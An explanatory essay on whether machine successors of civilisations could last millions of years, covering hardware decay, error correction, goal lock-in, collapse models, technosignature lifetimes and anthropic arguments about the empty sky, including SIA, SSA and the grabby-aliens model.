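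A fault in software that every site runs is the most obvious thing that could destroy them all at once. The fault could be harmless for ages until a rare combination of events triggered it everywhere, or it could arrive in an update. Distance gives some protection, because an update can't travel faster than light, and a colony 100 light-years away might hear, before installing anything, that the home system had gone quiet.

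The copies might also fight. Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other* describes work by the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan on whether such probes might be doing so. Machines that share a design know each other's weaknesses unusually well. Still, a war ends a successor civilisation only if no side can rebuild afterwards. If one side wins, the count still includes a machine society, though not the one its makers intended.

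A shared change of goals could also end the agents, less dramatically. If they all reason in the same way, an argument that persuades one to stop maintaining itself may persuade the rest. Energy is less of a worry over 100 million years, since a star like the Sun shines for billions, but even sites around different stars can depend on the same vulnerable supply. If five distant sites all buy their chips from one factory, all five could fail when that factory does.

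Using different software and suppliers at each site would make shared faults rarer, but it would also make agents at different sites more likely to develop different goals, which brings back the danger of war. There may be a good compromise, but it isn't obvious that any compromise would reduce the shared risk to one in a million per century, the figure on which the whole calculation depends.

### Wear and spare parts

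Even a successor with no enemies has to keep replacing its hardware. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026), an essay on the site Centauri Dreams, lists ways that machines, including any that do the repairs, deteriorate over tens of thousands of years in space. Radiation displaces atoms and makes metals brittle. Solder joints and thin films slowly diffuse into each other because they were never stable. Tin and zinc grow whiskers, which can short-circuit electronics. Bare metal surfaces weld together in a vacuum.

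To last, artificial agents would have to make new parts, and Marinko thinks people badly underestimate how hard that is. A 1980 NASA study of self-replicating factories assumed that they could make 90 to 96 per cent of their own components and import the rest. But the imported components include semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation, which are the hardest to make. Nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic, which comes from oil and so ultimately from living things. Making the heat-resistant lining that a furnace needs itself requires a furnace. Asteroids also lack the water, air and gravity that people use to separate useful minerals from rock.

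How long a society of artificial agents lasts depends on its supply of the parts it can't make. If it can't make chips, has to replace them every ten years and has enough stored for 50 replacements, it has about 500 years left, whether it can make 90 per cent of everything else or all of it.

Readers of the essay suggested solutions to some of these problems. Carbon-rich asteroids contain organic compounds, silicon dioxide could insulate low-voltage wiring, a spinning factory could supply its own gravity, and a shell of ice would block much of the radiation. A reader who seemed to know the chip industry thought that making semiconductors was by far the biggest obstacle, though space does provide a vacuum. Another pointed out that living things have been replicating themselves for billions of years. That shows that self-replication is possible in general, but a self-replicating machine would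 also have to make microchips, which bacteria don't need.

Marinko's doubts apply mainly to small probes, and are much weaker against a successor that stays where its makers lived. It would inherit their mines, refineries and chip factories, so it would only have to run an existing industrial economy, not fit one into a 500-kilogram seed. But a successor confined to one planetary system is more exposed to failures that affect all of it at once. Spreading widely would make it safer, but may be too difficult.

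### Copying errors

Information is much easier to preserve than hardware. Keep three copies of each bit, compare them regularly, and correct any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3 \approx 3e^2.$$

Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and the machine compares its copies once a year. With three copies, the rate of uncorrected errors is three in a trillion per bit per year, or about three errors a year in a program of a trillion bits. With five copies, the whole program has about one error in 100,000 years. With seven, it has about one in 30 billion years, which is far below a risk of $10^{-8}$ a year.

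The machine has to keep comparing the copies, though. If it waited a million years before checking, each copy of a bit would have a 43 per cent chance of being wrong, and a vote among three would reduce that only to 40 per cent. Voting also can't remove a mistake that was in the original program, because it preserves the mistake along with everything else.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating probes would break down even if their software stayed perfect. Kowald, who studies the biology of ageing, takes the idea from living cells. Ribosomes, the structures that build a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein, so existing ribosomes make the protein parts of new ones. If they are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can't make proteins at all, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a certain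 level of accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable value. A probe that cuts, welds and solders its successor would face the same problem.

Since nobody knows how such probes would work, Kowald uses a deliberately simple model. A probe of generation $n$ works at a fraction $S$ of full quality, and takes $T$ years to copy itself:

$$S(n) = q^n, \qquad T(n) = \frac{k}{S(n)-S_d}.$$

Each generation keeps a fraction $q$ of the previous one's quality, $k$ sets the speed of copying, and copying stops when quality falls to $S_d$. He chooses $q = 0.95$ and $S_d = 0.1$, and sets $k$ so that the first copy takes 500 years. The probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light between stars five light-years apart. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000 years. They never get beyond 225 light-years, because quality reaches the limit after 45 generations.

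The result follows from the assumption that nothing is ever corrected. Let $x = 1 - S$ be the share of quality that a probe has lost. Kowald's model is then the same as

$$x_{n+1} = a\,x_n + b, \qquad a = 0.95,\ b = 0.05,$$

where $b$ is the new damage in each generation and $a$ is the share of the parent's defects that the next generation inherits. The loss tends towards $b/(1-a)$, which is 1, or complete failure. If better inspection brings $a$ down to 0.94, the loss levels off at 83 per cent, and the probes go on copying for ever, although each copy takes more than 6,000 years. If inspection catches half of the inherited defects, so that $a$ is about 0.5, quality settles at 90 per cent and a copy takes 530 years. A small amount of correction is enough to turn a certain collapse into none.

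This kind of correction is possible because a machine can compare its products with a fixed standard, such as a wavelength of light, and not just with the worn machine that built it. Machinists can even make flat plates from three uneven ones by grinding them together in pairs. People have used tools to make other tools for thousands of years, and their precision has increased.

Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the catastrophe but thinks they would have no reason to. Biological designers live for a few thousand years at most, even without ageing, so they want results from nearby stars quickly. Inspection takes time and extra equipment, so the design that copies itself fastest does without it and eventually fails. The argument is quite good for short-lived designers with limited resources, but poor for a machine successor that expects to last a million years and has every reason to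 carry out the inspections. It also has to hold for every designer, since one patient civilisation could build probes that keep going.

### Can machines keep the same goals?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that digital agents could preserve their purposes as well as their code. In their view, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual task, would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values perfectly, far into the future. They argue that it would also be feasible to run institutions that would, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.

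The first part concerns information storage, and calculations of copying errors support it. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors read the founding documents differently. A digital institution could keep its founding agents as saved copies. Before changing its rules or upgrading its members, it could run several of these copies, ask whether they approved, and follow the majority.

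It's harder to be confident about the second part. The saved copies would be judging a world their makers never imagined, so they could make mistakes even if they were perfectly preserved. If the institution makes one major revision every ten years, and each time a saved copy has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly approving a fatal change, the institution lasts 100,000 years on average with a single judge. Three independent judges would raise that to about 330 million years. But the judges are copies, so an argument that fools one may well fool the others. If 1 per cent of such mistakes fool all three, the mean drops to about ten million years. If 10 per cent do, it drops to about a million, and if the judges are identical and make every mistake together, it falls back to 100,000.

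An institution could avoid revisions by freezing its agents completely, but it could then no longer learn. That seems rash if it must handle unforeseen events over a hundred million years.

The claim is also only about what is feasible, while the number of machine successors depends on what civilisations actually do. Somebody has to want such an institution, build it correctly and give it enough power to fend off rivals. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky names the idea of societies that are stable for billions of years as one of the weakest points in his argument about the importance of this century. He calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy", and it then relied partly on informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*.

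For the count of civilisations, however, stable goals are neither necessary nor sufficient. A machine society could change all its goals every thousand years and still count, even if its makers had failed to give it the goals they intended. But perfect stability shortens a successor's life if its goal can be completed. How long a successor lasts depends on whether every set of goals it adopts gives it a reason to continue.

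### Machines that stop with their makers

The opposing view is that machines will never become independent enough for any of this to matter. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, presents the depopulation hypothesis described earlier, in which intelligent species die out because they have too few children. He forecasts that if the world's fertility rate settles at 1.35 births per woman, the population will fall to about 10,000 around the year 3000. He expects machines and AI to take over more of the work as the population shrinks.

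That raises the question of why other species' machines haven't colonised the Galaxy. Dougan answers that machines don't become conscious but remain tools, and that when the last of their makers dies they "will simply no longer be needed and will cease to operate".

He takes the fact that we see no machines colonising the universe as evidence that machines won't become conscious. This is very weak evidence, because we would also see none if civilisations were extremely rare, if their machines broke down, or if the machines stayed at home.

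Dougan's argument also needs a link between consciousness and self-maintenance, but he doesn't supply one. Bacteria have repaired their DNA, found food and reproduced for billions of years, although hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. A machine that maintains itself has to detect faults, get energy and make or fetch spare parts. Engineers can describe each of these tasks without mentioning experience. Nobody knows whether coping with a million years of unexpected problems takes general intelligence, or whether general intelligence always brings consciousness with it. If both are true, sufficiently capable machines will be conscious, which is the opposite of Dougan's conclusion.

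Machines can also keep running when nobody needs them. A solar-powered pump carries on after its owner dies, until something breaks. Whether a civilisation's machines stop therefore depends on how much of their upkeep is automatic. A slow decline in population gives people centuries to automate it, and the shrinking workforce would give them a strong reason to do so. Of the ways a species might die out, Dougan's seems one of the most likely to leave working machines behind.

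He is right about today's machines. AI depends on people for nearly everything outside the computer. People run the power stations, repair the grid and deliver the fuel. They also build and run the chip factories, which Marinko says draw on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Technicians replace failed processors, disks and cooling pumps in data centres. AI can write software and help to run some of this equipment, but no group of machines yet runs the whole process from mining raw materials to making chips without people.

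If everyone disappeared tomorrow, most data centres would probably stop within days, when their backup generators ran out of fuel. If the electricity stayed on but 5 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be gone in under 14 years, and after 200 years about one in 28,000 would still work. A program could move from chip to chip, but without a factory to make new ones it would eventually have nothing to run on. This limit reflects today's industry and need not apply to future machines, but it means that an AI clever enough to replace its makers might still be unable to outlive them.

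### Collapse and recovery

A society can also break down without ending. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years, running each one 200 times. Each society uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for 20 to 100 years in most scenarios, recovers part of its original resources and starts again. Blanco and colleagues measure the duty cycle, which is the share of the 1,000 years during which the society is active.

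| Scenario | Chance of disaster per year | Average number of collapses | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Transhumanism | 1 in 2,000 | Under 1 | 0.99 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 0 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Ouroboros | 0 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Restoration | 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.57 |
| Living with the Land | 0 | 6.6 | 0.38 |

These results depend almost entirely on the inputs, which Blanco and colleagues say they did not take from observation. The Golden Age never collapses because its inputs include no disasters or resource use. In the Transhumanism scenario, resources would last for 25,000 years, so only disasters matter. If the chance of a disaster is one in 2,000 each year, about 61 per cent of runs should avoid one for 1,000 years; in the simulation, roughly two-thirds did.

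The 1,000-year limit also makes the fragile societies look active for more of the time than they would be in the long run. In Living with the Land, the original resources last for 240 years, but after each collapse the society recovers only enough for 24 years of activity, followed by another 100 years of dormancy. Over a million years, the first 240 years would barely affect the average, and the duty cycle would be $24/124$, or about 0.19, half the published figure.

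Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they left out how post-biological intelligence might affect a society's detectable traces. They describe the Transhumanism society as post-biological, but it differs from the others only in the numbers assigned to it, and the simulation includes no copied software or chip factories that it could lose. The simulation therefore can't show how long machines last, but its distinction between a collapse and a final end is useful.

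In the model, every collapse leads to a recovery. Let $h$ now be the yearly chance of collapse, and let $g$ be the chance that a given collapse is permanent. If the dormant periods are short, the mean lifetime is

$$\bar{L} \approx \frac{1}{h\,g}.$$

At the Transhumanism rate of one collapse every 2,000 years, a society would last 100 million years if only one collapse in 50,000 were final. A very long-lived successor could thus collapse and recover many times. It would need a way to restart itself that almost never failed, such as sealed stores of chips, designs and simple machines that other machines could bring back into use. Blanco and colleagues find that, in most scenarios where society collapses, the share of resources it gets back and the rate at which it uses them matter more than the frequency of disasters.

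They multiply the duty cycle by the length of the period to get an effective detectable lifetime, and suggest that the sky may be quiet because most civilisations are active only some of the time. This can explain only a small part of the silence. Even their least active society is active 38 per cent of the time, or 19 per cent in the long run, which would reduce the number of detectable civilisations by a factor of about three to five, whereas the birth rate is uncertain by many powers of ten.

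### How long the traces last

Some traces would bridge the gaps. Blanco and colleagues estimate the chance of finding a trace that persists for $T_i$ years after a society stops as

$$p_i = D + \min\left(\frac{T_i}{1{,}000},\ 1-D\right),$$

where $D$ is the duty cycle. Nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel disappears from the air within days, so it adds nothing. The refrigerant CFC-12 lasts about 140 years, which adds 0.14. Carbon tetrafluoride, an industrial gas, lasts about 50,000 years and would show throughout. The formula adds each trace's lifetime only once, however many times the society collapses. That is too cautious, because a gas that lasts 140 years would still be there after every 60-year gap.

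Solid objects vary even more in how long they last. A dense belt of satellites in high orbit might take tens of thousands of years to break up. A rigid structure around a star could drift or collapse within a few centuries if nothing kept it in position, while a swarm of separate collectors might last far longer.

A search is much more likely to find traces that last a long time. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* sorts traces into Type A, which last about a thousand years, Type B, about a million, and Type C, about a billion. For one trace to be detectable within 1,000 light-years today, that region must have produced about ten million of Type A over the Galaxy's history, 10,000 of Type B, or ten of Type C. The region has about ten million stars, so for Type A, nearly every star would have needed a civilisation.

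It doesn't follow that long-lasting traces exist. In Balbi and Grimaldi's Lindy's-law model, described earlier, long-lasting emissions become rarer as the exponent $\alpha$ rises. The model covers only technoemissions, their term for traces that need energy and maintenance, such as radio transmissions. It leaves out relics and pollutants, which can persist without maintenance.

Blanco and colleagues cite this analysis for the claim that, with an exponent of two or more, the first trace we detect will probably last less than a century. This claim is too strong, because the traces present at any given time last much longer than average. The table uses Balbi and Grimaldi's formula, with lifetimes from one year to a billion years and a constant rate of new emissions.

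| Exponent $\alpha$ | 95% of all emissions last less than | 95% of detected emissions last less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 million years | 950 million years |
| 2 | 20 years | 350 million years |
| 2.2 | 12 years | 860,000 years |
| 2.5 | 7 years | 400 years |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 20 years |

With an exponent of exactly two, half of all detected emissions would last more than 30,000 years. This median falls below a century only when the exponent exceeds about 2.65, and even then the result depends on the one-year minimum. With a minimum of a century, the 20 years in the bottom row would become 2,000.

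Short-lived emissions would have to be very common for us to find any. With an exponent of three, Balbi and Grimaldi calculate that about one new emission a year must have begun in the Galaxy over the past ten billion years for one to be detectable from Earth now. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation a century, each civilisation would have to produce about a hundred separate emissions. That is conceivable for a species that builds many transmitters, but most of those transmitters would also have to be powerful enough for us to notice.

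## What the empty sky implies about where the filter lies

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg and colleagues argue that the empty sky shouldn't surprise anyone, because astronomers never had good grounds to expect other civilisations. If they are right, the sky could look as it does even if AI had never destroyed a civilisation, and we don't need wars between AIs, or machines that hide or break down, to explain it.

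### How best guesses hide an empty Galaxy

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with a toy example. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or about 100 civilisations among the Galaxy's 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty Galaxy is then $e^{-100}$, or about $3.7\times10^{-44}$, so the silence looks like a paradox. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the Galaxy is empty 21.45 per cent of the time.

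The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but half of the random draws give fewer than about nine.

Sandberg and colleagues then treated the Drake equation in the same way. When they combined published estimates of each factor at random, $N$ averaged 53 million civilisations in the Galaxy but was below one in 30 per cent of cases. In 10 per cent, it was so low that we would be alone in the observable universe. With their own ranges for the factors, which De Visscher later used, these chances rose to 52 and 38 per cent.

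Most of this comes from one factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the estimated chance that we are alone in the Galaxy is still 41 per cent.

### What the silence does to each factor

Those figures describe what someone should expect before looking at the sky. The next table shows how different kinds of silence change them. The last two columns give the median fraction of habitable planets with life, $f_l$, and the median lifetime of a civilisation, $L$.

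| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median $f_l$ | Median $L$ (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 450,000 |
| No civilisation that uses a whole galaxy's light | 66% | 54% | $4\times10^{-19}$ | 900,000 |
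| No settlement of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | $3\times10^{-38}$ | 1 million |

Belief shifts towards rare life because the estimate of how easily life begins has by far the widest range. Lifetimes span eight powers of ten, while the curve for how easily life begins has a standard deviation of 50, so most of the ways to get an empty Galaxy involve rare life. Once life begins on only about one planet in $10^{37}$, how long civilisations last makes no difference to the count, so the median lifetime in the bottom row returns to a million years.

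$L$ would be short if AI usually ended civilisations early, and long if machine successors usually lasted. The silence barely changes the estimate of $L$, so on these assumptions it is very weak evidence about either outcome. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that pessimism about humanity's survival has no basis in the Fermi question.

But this depends on how rare life could be. The case for such a wide range rests partly on a thought experiment in which a protein tries out shapes at random and would need more than $10^{200}$ times the age of the universe to fold. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected those that do, and nobody knows whether chemistry before life had a similar shortcut.

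A narrower range gives a very different answer. If life appears on between 1 and 100 per cent of habitable planets, with each power of ten equally likely, and the other ranges stay the same, the chance that $N$ is below one falls to about 20 per cent, and we can't be alone in the observable universe. If we then learned that $N$ was below one, the median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime would drop from a million years to about a thousand. The silence would be strong evidence that civilisations are short-lived, because no other factor could vary enough to account for it.

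Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion can fail if the uncertainty in the earlier factors is less than about seven powers of ten, or if the later factor $f_c$ is radically uncertain. The bottom row of the table also uses a model in which any civilisation would settle the Galaxy if it had time. Someone who thinks that AI nearly always prevents settlement would reject that model, and could attribute much of the silence to AI rather than to the rarity of life.

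They also give our own existence no weight as evidence, because of the selection effect that undermined Bailey's argument: anyone who can ask the question lives on a planet with life. Baak and Snoek disagree. They think a theory should be judged by how probable it made the evidence beforehand, just as a run of heads counts against a fair coin even after the tosses are over. If a theory predicts an average of $n$ civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is

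$$1-e^{-n}.$$

This is below 5 per cent when $n$ is less than 0.051, so they exclude such theories. In their rerun of the calculation, the chance that we are alone falls from 48 to 32 per cent for the Galaxy and from 26 to 2.4 per cent for the observable universe. They haven't yet combined this with the evidence from silence, which raises the chance that we are alone.

### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

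Baak and Snoek's rule penalises theories on which probably nobody would exist, but barely distinguishes between ten civilisations and ten billion. The self-indication assumption (SIA) instead weights each theory by the number of observers it puts in our situation, so a theory with ten billion civilisations like ours gets a billion times as much weight as one with ten.

The main rival is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which we should reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, the reference class. Let $P(H)$ be the probability of hypothesis $H$ beforehand, $n_H$ the number of observers it puts in our exact situation, and $r_H$ the size of the reference class if it is true. The two rules are then

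$$P_{\text{SIA}}(H) \propto P(H)\,n_H, \qquad P_{\text{SSA}}(H) \propto P(H)\,\frac{n_H}{r_H}.$$

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, explains the difference in terms of the alternative to our being here. Under SSA, the alternative is that we are some other member of the reference class, while under SIA it is that nobody in our situation exists.

In a standard example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Before anyone looks at a room number, SIA makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads, while SSA leaves the odds even. Someone then learns that their room is one of the first ten. Both outcomes put ten people in those rooms, so SIA now gives even odds. Under SSA, the chance of being in one of them was 100 per cent if the coin landed heads and 1 per cent if it landed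 tails, so heads becomes about 99 per cent likely.

The SSA result is a small-scale version of the Doomsday Argument. If people are numbered in order of birth, our low number is evidence that there won't be many more people. As *The Noonday Argument* (2021) describes, SIA is the most common reply, because it makes large populations more probable at the start and our low number only cancels that increase.

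### The worked example

A comment on the sceptical LessWrong post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* applies the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the empty sky. The commenter divides the possibilities into four and gives each an illustrative probability.

| Hypothesis | Before looking | After finding silence | After also applying SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
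| It is common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | About 50% |
| It is common but destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% | About 50% |
| It is rare | 70% | 87.5% | Almost 0% |

Silence rules out the top row. Dividing its 20 per cent among the other three rows in proportion to their prior probabilities raises each by a quarter. The chance of common self-destruction rises by little more than one percentage point. This illustrates the commenter's main point that we can infer little about our future from silence alone unless we were already confident that intelligence is common.

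SIA then weights the two surviving "common" hypotheses by the much larger number of civilisations they contain. If civilisations are a million times more frequent under those hypotheses, the chance that intelligence is rare drops to 0.0007 per cent, but if they are only a hundred times more frequent, it is still 6.5 per cent. The two "common" hypotheses remain equally likely because each started at 5 per cent and they contain the same number of civilisations like ours.

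SSA gives a different result. If the reference class is civilisations at our stage, every member sees an empty sky under all three remaining hypotheses, so the probability that intelligence is rare stays at 87.5 per cent.

Garrett's war belongs in the self-destruction row, and quiet machine successors belong in the invisible one, so someone who accepts SIA should take both much more seriously than the silence alone would justify. AI that kills its makers and then spreads visibly belongs in the top row, so SIA doesn't offset the evidence against it from the empty sky.

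### Grace's argument against an AI expansion

The general argument comes from *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010). SIA favours hypotheses on which many civilisations get as far as we have, so most of the Great Filter is probably ahead of us.

The shift can be large. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours, multiplied by the chance that such a civilisation expands, is one in ten billion. Suppose also that every power of ten for the first chance is equally likely, from one in ten billion up to one. Then there is a 10 per cent chance that more than a tenth of stars produce a civilisation like ours. Weighting by the number of civilisations raises this to 90 per cent, and in those cases fewer than one civilisation in a billion expands. The real shift would be smaller, because with so many civilisations, some would be close enough for us to notice.

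Grace later applied the argument to AI. No earlier civilisation in our region can have built an AI that takes over everything within reach, or its machines would already be here. If we are about to build one, the whole Great Filter must lie behind us, and ours is probably the only civilisation to have got this far. On rival hypotheses, a great many civilisations reach our stage and stop. SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of civilisations at our stage, so if a rival hypothesis has a million, even odds become a million to one against the AI expansion.

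The empty sky makes peaceful and hostile machine expansion across the Galaxy equally unlikely. It is more consistent with disasters that stop a civilisation and leave nothing to spread.

Under SSA, Grace finds that the answer depends on whether the reference class includes AIs. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose that an AI expansion would replace humanity after another 100 billion people and create $10^{17}$ machine observers. Suppose also that without the expansion there would eventually be ten trillion people and no machine observers.

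| Reference class | Chance of being among the first 100 billion if AI expands | The same chance if it doesn't | Effect on the odds of an expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AIs | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 times lower |
| People only | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 50 times higher |

The same facts support opposite forecasts, depending on whether we include AIs among the observers we compare ourselves with. If we include them, an expansion would make us extremely untypical, so we should expect it not to happen. If we exclude them, an expansion means that humanity ends soon, which makes our early place in history unsurprising.

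Grace's thesis compared three rules for this kind of reasoning. According to its abstract, which *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reproduces, two of them reliably imply that people underestimate the risk of extinction. The third, SSA, usually implies this too, but gives different results for some values of the model's parameters.

### The main objections to each rule

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possible laws of nature to two theories. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd, but the argument for a late filter also infers that a hypothesis is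 more likely because it implies more observers.

A more specific problem arises if machines can simulate people. Xu develops it in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. SIA favours hypotheses with many observers who have our evidence, and those observers can be simulated. A machine civilisation that filled many galaxies and used a small part of its resources to simulate its past could create vastly more of them than arise naturally. If it created a trillion times as many, SIA would favour successful expansion by a trillion to one over a universe where civilisations keep dying at our stage.

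On this argument, we are probably in a simulation, and SIA provides little evidence about whether real civilisations face a late filter. Xu doesn't endorse SIA or this conclusion, but argues that anyone willing to let the number of observers override their other evidence should count the simulated ones too. For machine successors, this nearly reverses Grace's argument, because SIA most favours hypotheses in which some successors expand successfully.

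Stuart Armstrong raised a different difficulty in *SIA won't doom you*, shortly after accepting Grace's argument. He points out that we know roughly how old the Galaxy is. A civilisation that saw no aliens 2,000 years after the Galaxy formed would have no reason to suspect a filter, while one that saw none a trillion years later would have overwhelming evidence for a filter. When we apply SIA, we should therefore count only civilisations that reach our stage at about our time, and we need a further argument to conclude anything about what happens next.

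He also thinks the result depends on the starting probabilities. In one of his examples, there are four equally likely worlds, two with early filters and two with late ones. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations as the other. SIA doubles the weight of the more populous world in each pair, so the chance of a late filter stays at one half. With other starting probabilities, SIA raises the chance of an early filter from 10 per cent to 12.

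Grace replied that SIA favours a late filter in any world of a given size, and that one can always avoid the shift by assuming that early-filter worlds are larger. This is a good reply, since nobody has a reason to think they are. Armstrong himself expected that a fuller analysis would still show a slightly higher chance of doom. Another commenter noted that SIA also favours infinite universes, where the number of civilisations like ours is infinite whether they are common or rare, so SIA can't be used to compare the two cases.

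In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković examines several reasons to accept SIA and finds them flawed or inconclusive. He treats the rule largely as an attempt to escape the Doomsday Argument.

SSA avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem, but it needs a reference class and provides no way to choose one. Grace's two forecasts show how much the choice matters. The class could reasonably be all humans, all technological beings or everyone who wonders about aliens, and no fact seems to make one of these choices correct.

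### What a search of other galaxies would add

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, put SIA into a model of the whole universe. Civilisations like ours arise at random at an unknown rate $\gamma$. A fraction $q$ of them expand between galaxies in every direction at a speed $v$, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. They fill every galaxy they reach and never stop. By now, the share of space that nobody has taken is

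$$g = e^{-\gamma q v^3 s},$$

where $s$ is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation and the expansion of the universe.

The number of civilisations that find themselves in empty space today is proportional to $\gamma g$, and SIA weights each hypothesis by this number. Olson and Ord treat every power of ten for $\gamma$ as equally likely, over a very wide range. Summing over all those values gives the weight for each combination of $q$ and $v$:

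$$\int \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\gamma\,e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}\,d\gamma \;\propto\; \frac{1}{q\,v^3}.$$

So SIA makes it more probable that civilisations seldom expand, and that those that do expand slowly, because more civilisations like ours can then arise. Someone who thought it equally likely that half of all civilisations expand or that only one in a thousand do should now favour one in a thousand by 500 to one. If they gave equal odds to top expansion speeds of $0.1c$ and $0.9c$, they should now be 99.9 per cent confident in $0.1c$.

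Suppose astronomers then search for expanding civilisations and find none. The expected number within sight is $\gamma q(1-v^3)s$, so a perfect search multiplies each weight by $e^{-\gamma q(1-v^3)s}$. Multiplying the two exponentials together makes $v^3$ disappear:

$$e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}\,e^{-\gamma q(1-v^3)s} = e^{-\gamma q s}.$$

The weight is now proportional to $1/q$ alone. Estimates of speed return to what they were before we applied SIA, because slow expanders would have been easy to see and we see none. Even a search that would have spotted only a tenth of the expanders within sight would reduce the odds for $0.1c$ over $0.9c$ from 729 to one to about 7.5 to one.

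The pessimism about $q$ remains. A null search shows that $\gamma$ and $q$ can't both be large, but not which is small. Only humanity's own success would settle that. If we began to expand, we would multiply the probability of each hypothesis by $q$, which exactly cancels the $1/q$. Olson and Ord point out that this would come too late to help us prepare.

They also show that SIA makes every universal obstacle look worse. If a civilisation has to survive several independent dangers, so that $q = q_1 q_2 q_3$, we should lower our estimate of each factor, such as the chance of surviving nuclear weapons ($q_1$) and the chance of surviving AI ($q_2$).

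In the model, $q$ is the chance that a civilisation leads to expansion, either by its original members or by a machine successor that killed them. Surviving AI is therefore a separate hurdle only if a deadly AI wouldn't expand by itself. The $1/q$ penalty makes both kinds of expansion less likely but doesn't determine which is more common. As with Grace's argument, SIA raises the estimated risk from an AI that destroys everything and then stops, and lowers the estimated risk from one that takes over other galaxies.

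Olson and Ord think SIA can be tested. Before a thorough search for expanders, it predicts that the highest practical speed for spacecraft will be disappointingly low. Breakthrough Starshot, a project that aims to send tiny probes to nearby stars at $0.2c$, should therefore run into unexpected trouble. If much higher speeds turn out to be practical, that would count against SIA, and so against the extra pessimism about human survival. But existing searches have already weakened the prediction by an unknown amount, since nobody has worked out what share of expanders they would have found. Starshot could also fail for ordinary reasons, so its failure would only weakly support SIA.

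### Expanding civilisations as a deadline

Machine successors play a different role in the "grabby aliens" model, in which Hanson and colleagues use expanding civilisations to explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history.

The puzzle comes from the hard steps life must get through, such as the origin of complex cells. If a planet needs $n$ steps that each usually take much longer than the time available, its chance of completing them all grows as the $n$th power of that time. Hanson and colleagues estimate from Earth's history that $n$ is between three and nine or more, and take six as a middle value. With six steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as another would be a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

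About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last 2,000 times as long. If planets around them can support life, nearly all civilisations should appear trillions of years from now. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, humanity is among the earliest 11 per cent of civilisations in the six-step model.

Hanson and colleagues propose that there is a deadline. Their grabby civilisations are the "loud" aliens mentioned earlier, and each lasts until another one displaces it. Before long they will have filled the universe, so a civilisation that begins under an empty sky has to begin early. Fitting the model to our date, to the number of hard steps and to the absence of visible expanders gives these results:

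- Grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe.
- They spread at more than half the speed of light, since we would probably see slower ones.
- Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.
- If our descendants expand, they will meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

The model doesn't specify whether expanders are biological, but machine successors fit it well because expanders must last for billions of years. Such aliens would be very numerous in the universe but absent from our Galaxy. They help to explain why we arose when we did, but the lack of other civilisations in the Galaxy follows mostly from how rarely civilisations arise.

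We can also use the model to estimate the number of quiet civilisations. Let $R$ be the number of quiet civilisations for each grabby one. With the middle estimate of six steps, $R$ has to exceed about 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in the Galaxy. If each civilisation lasts a million years, $R$ has to exceed ten million before we should expect one there now.

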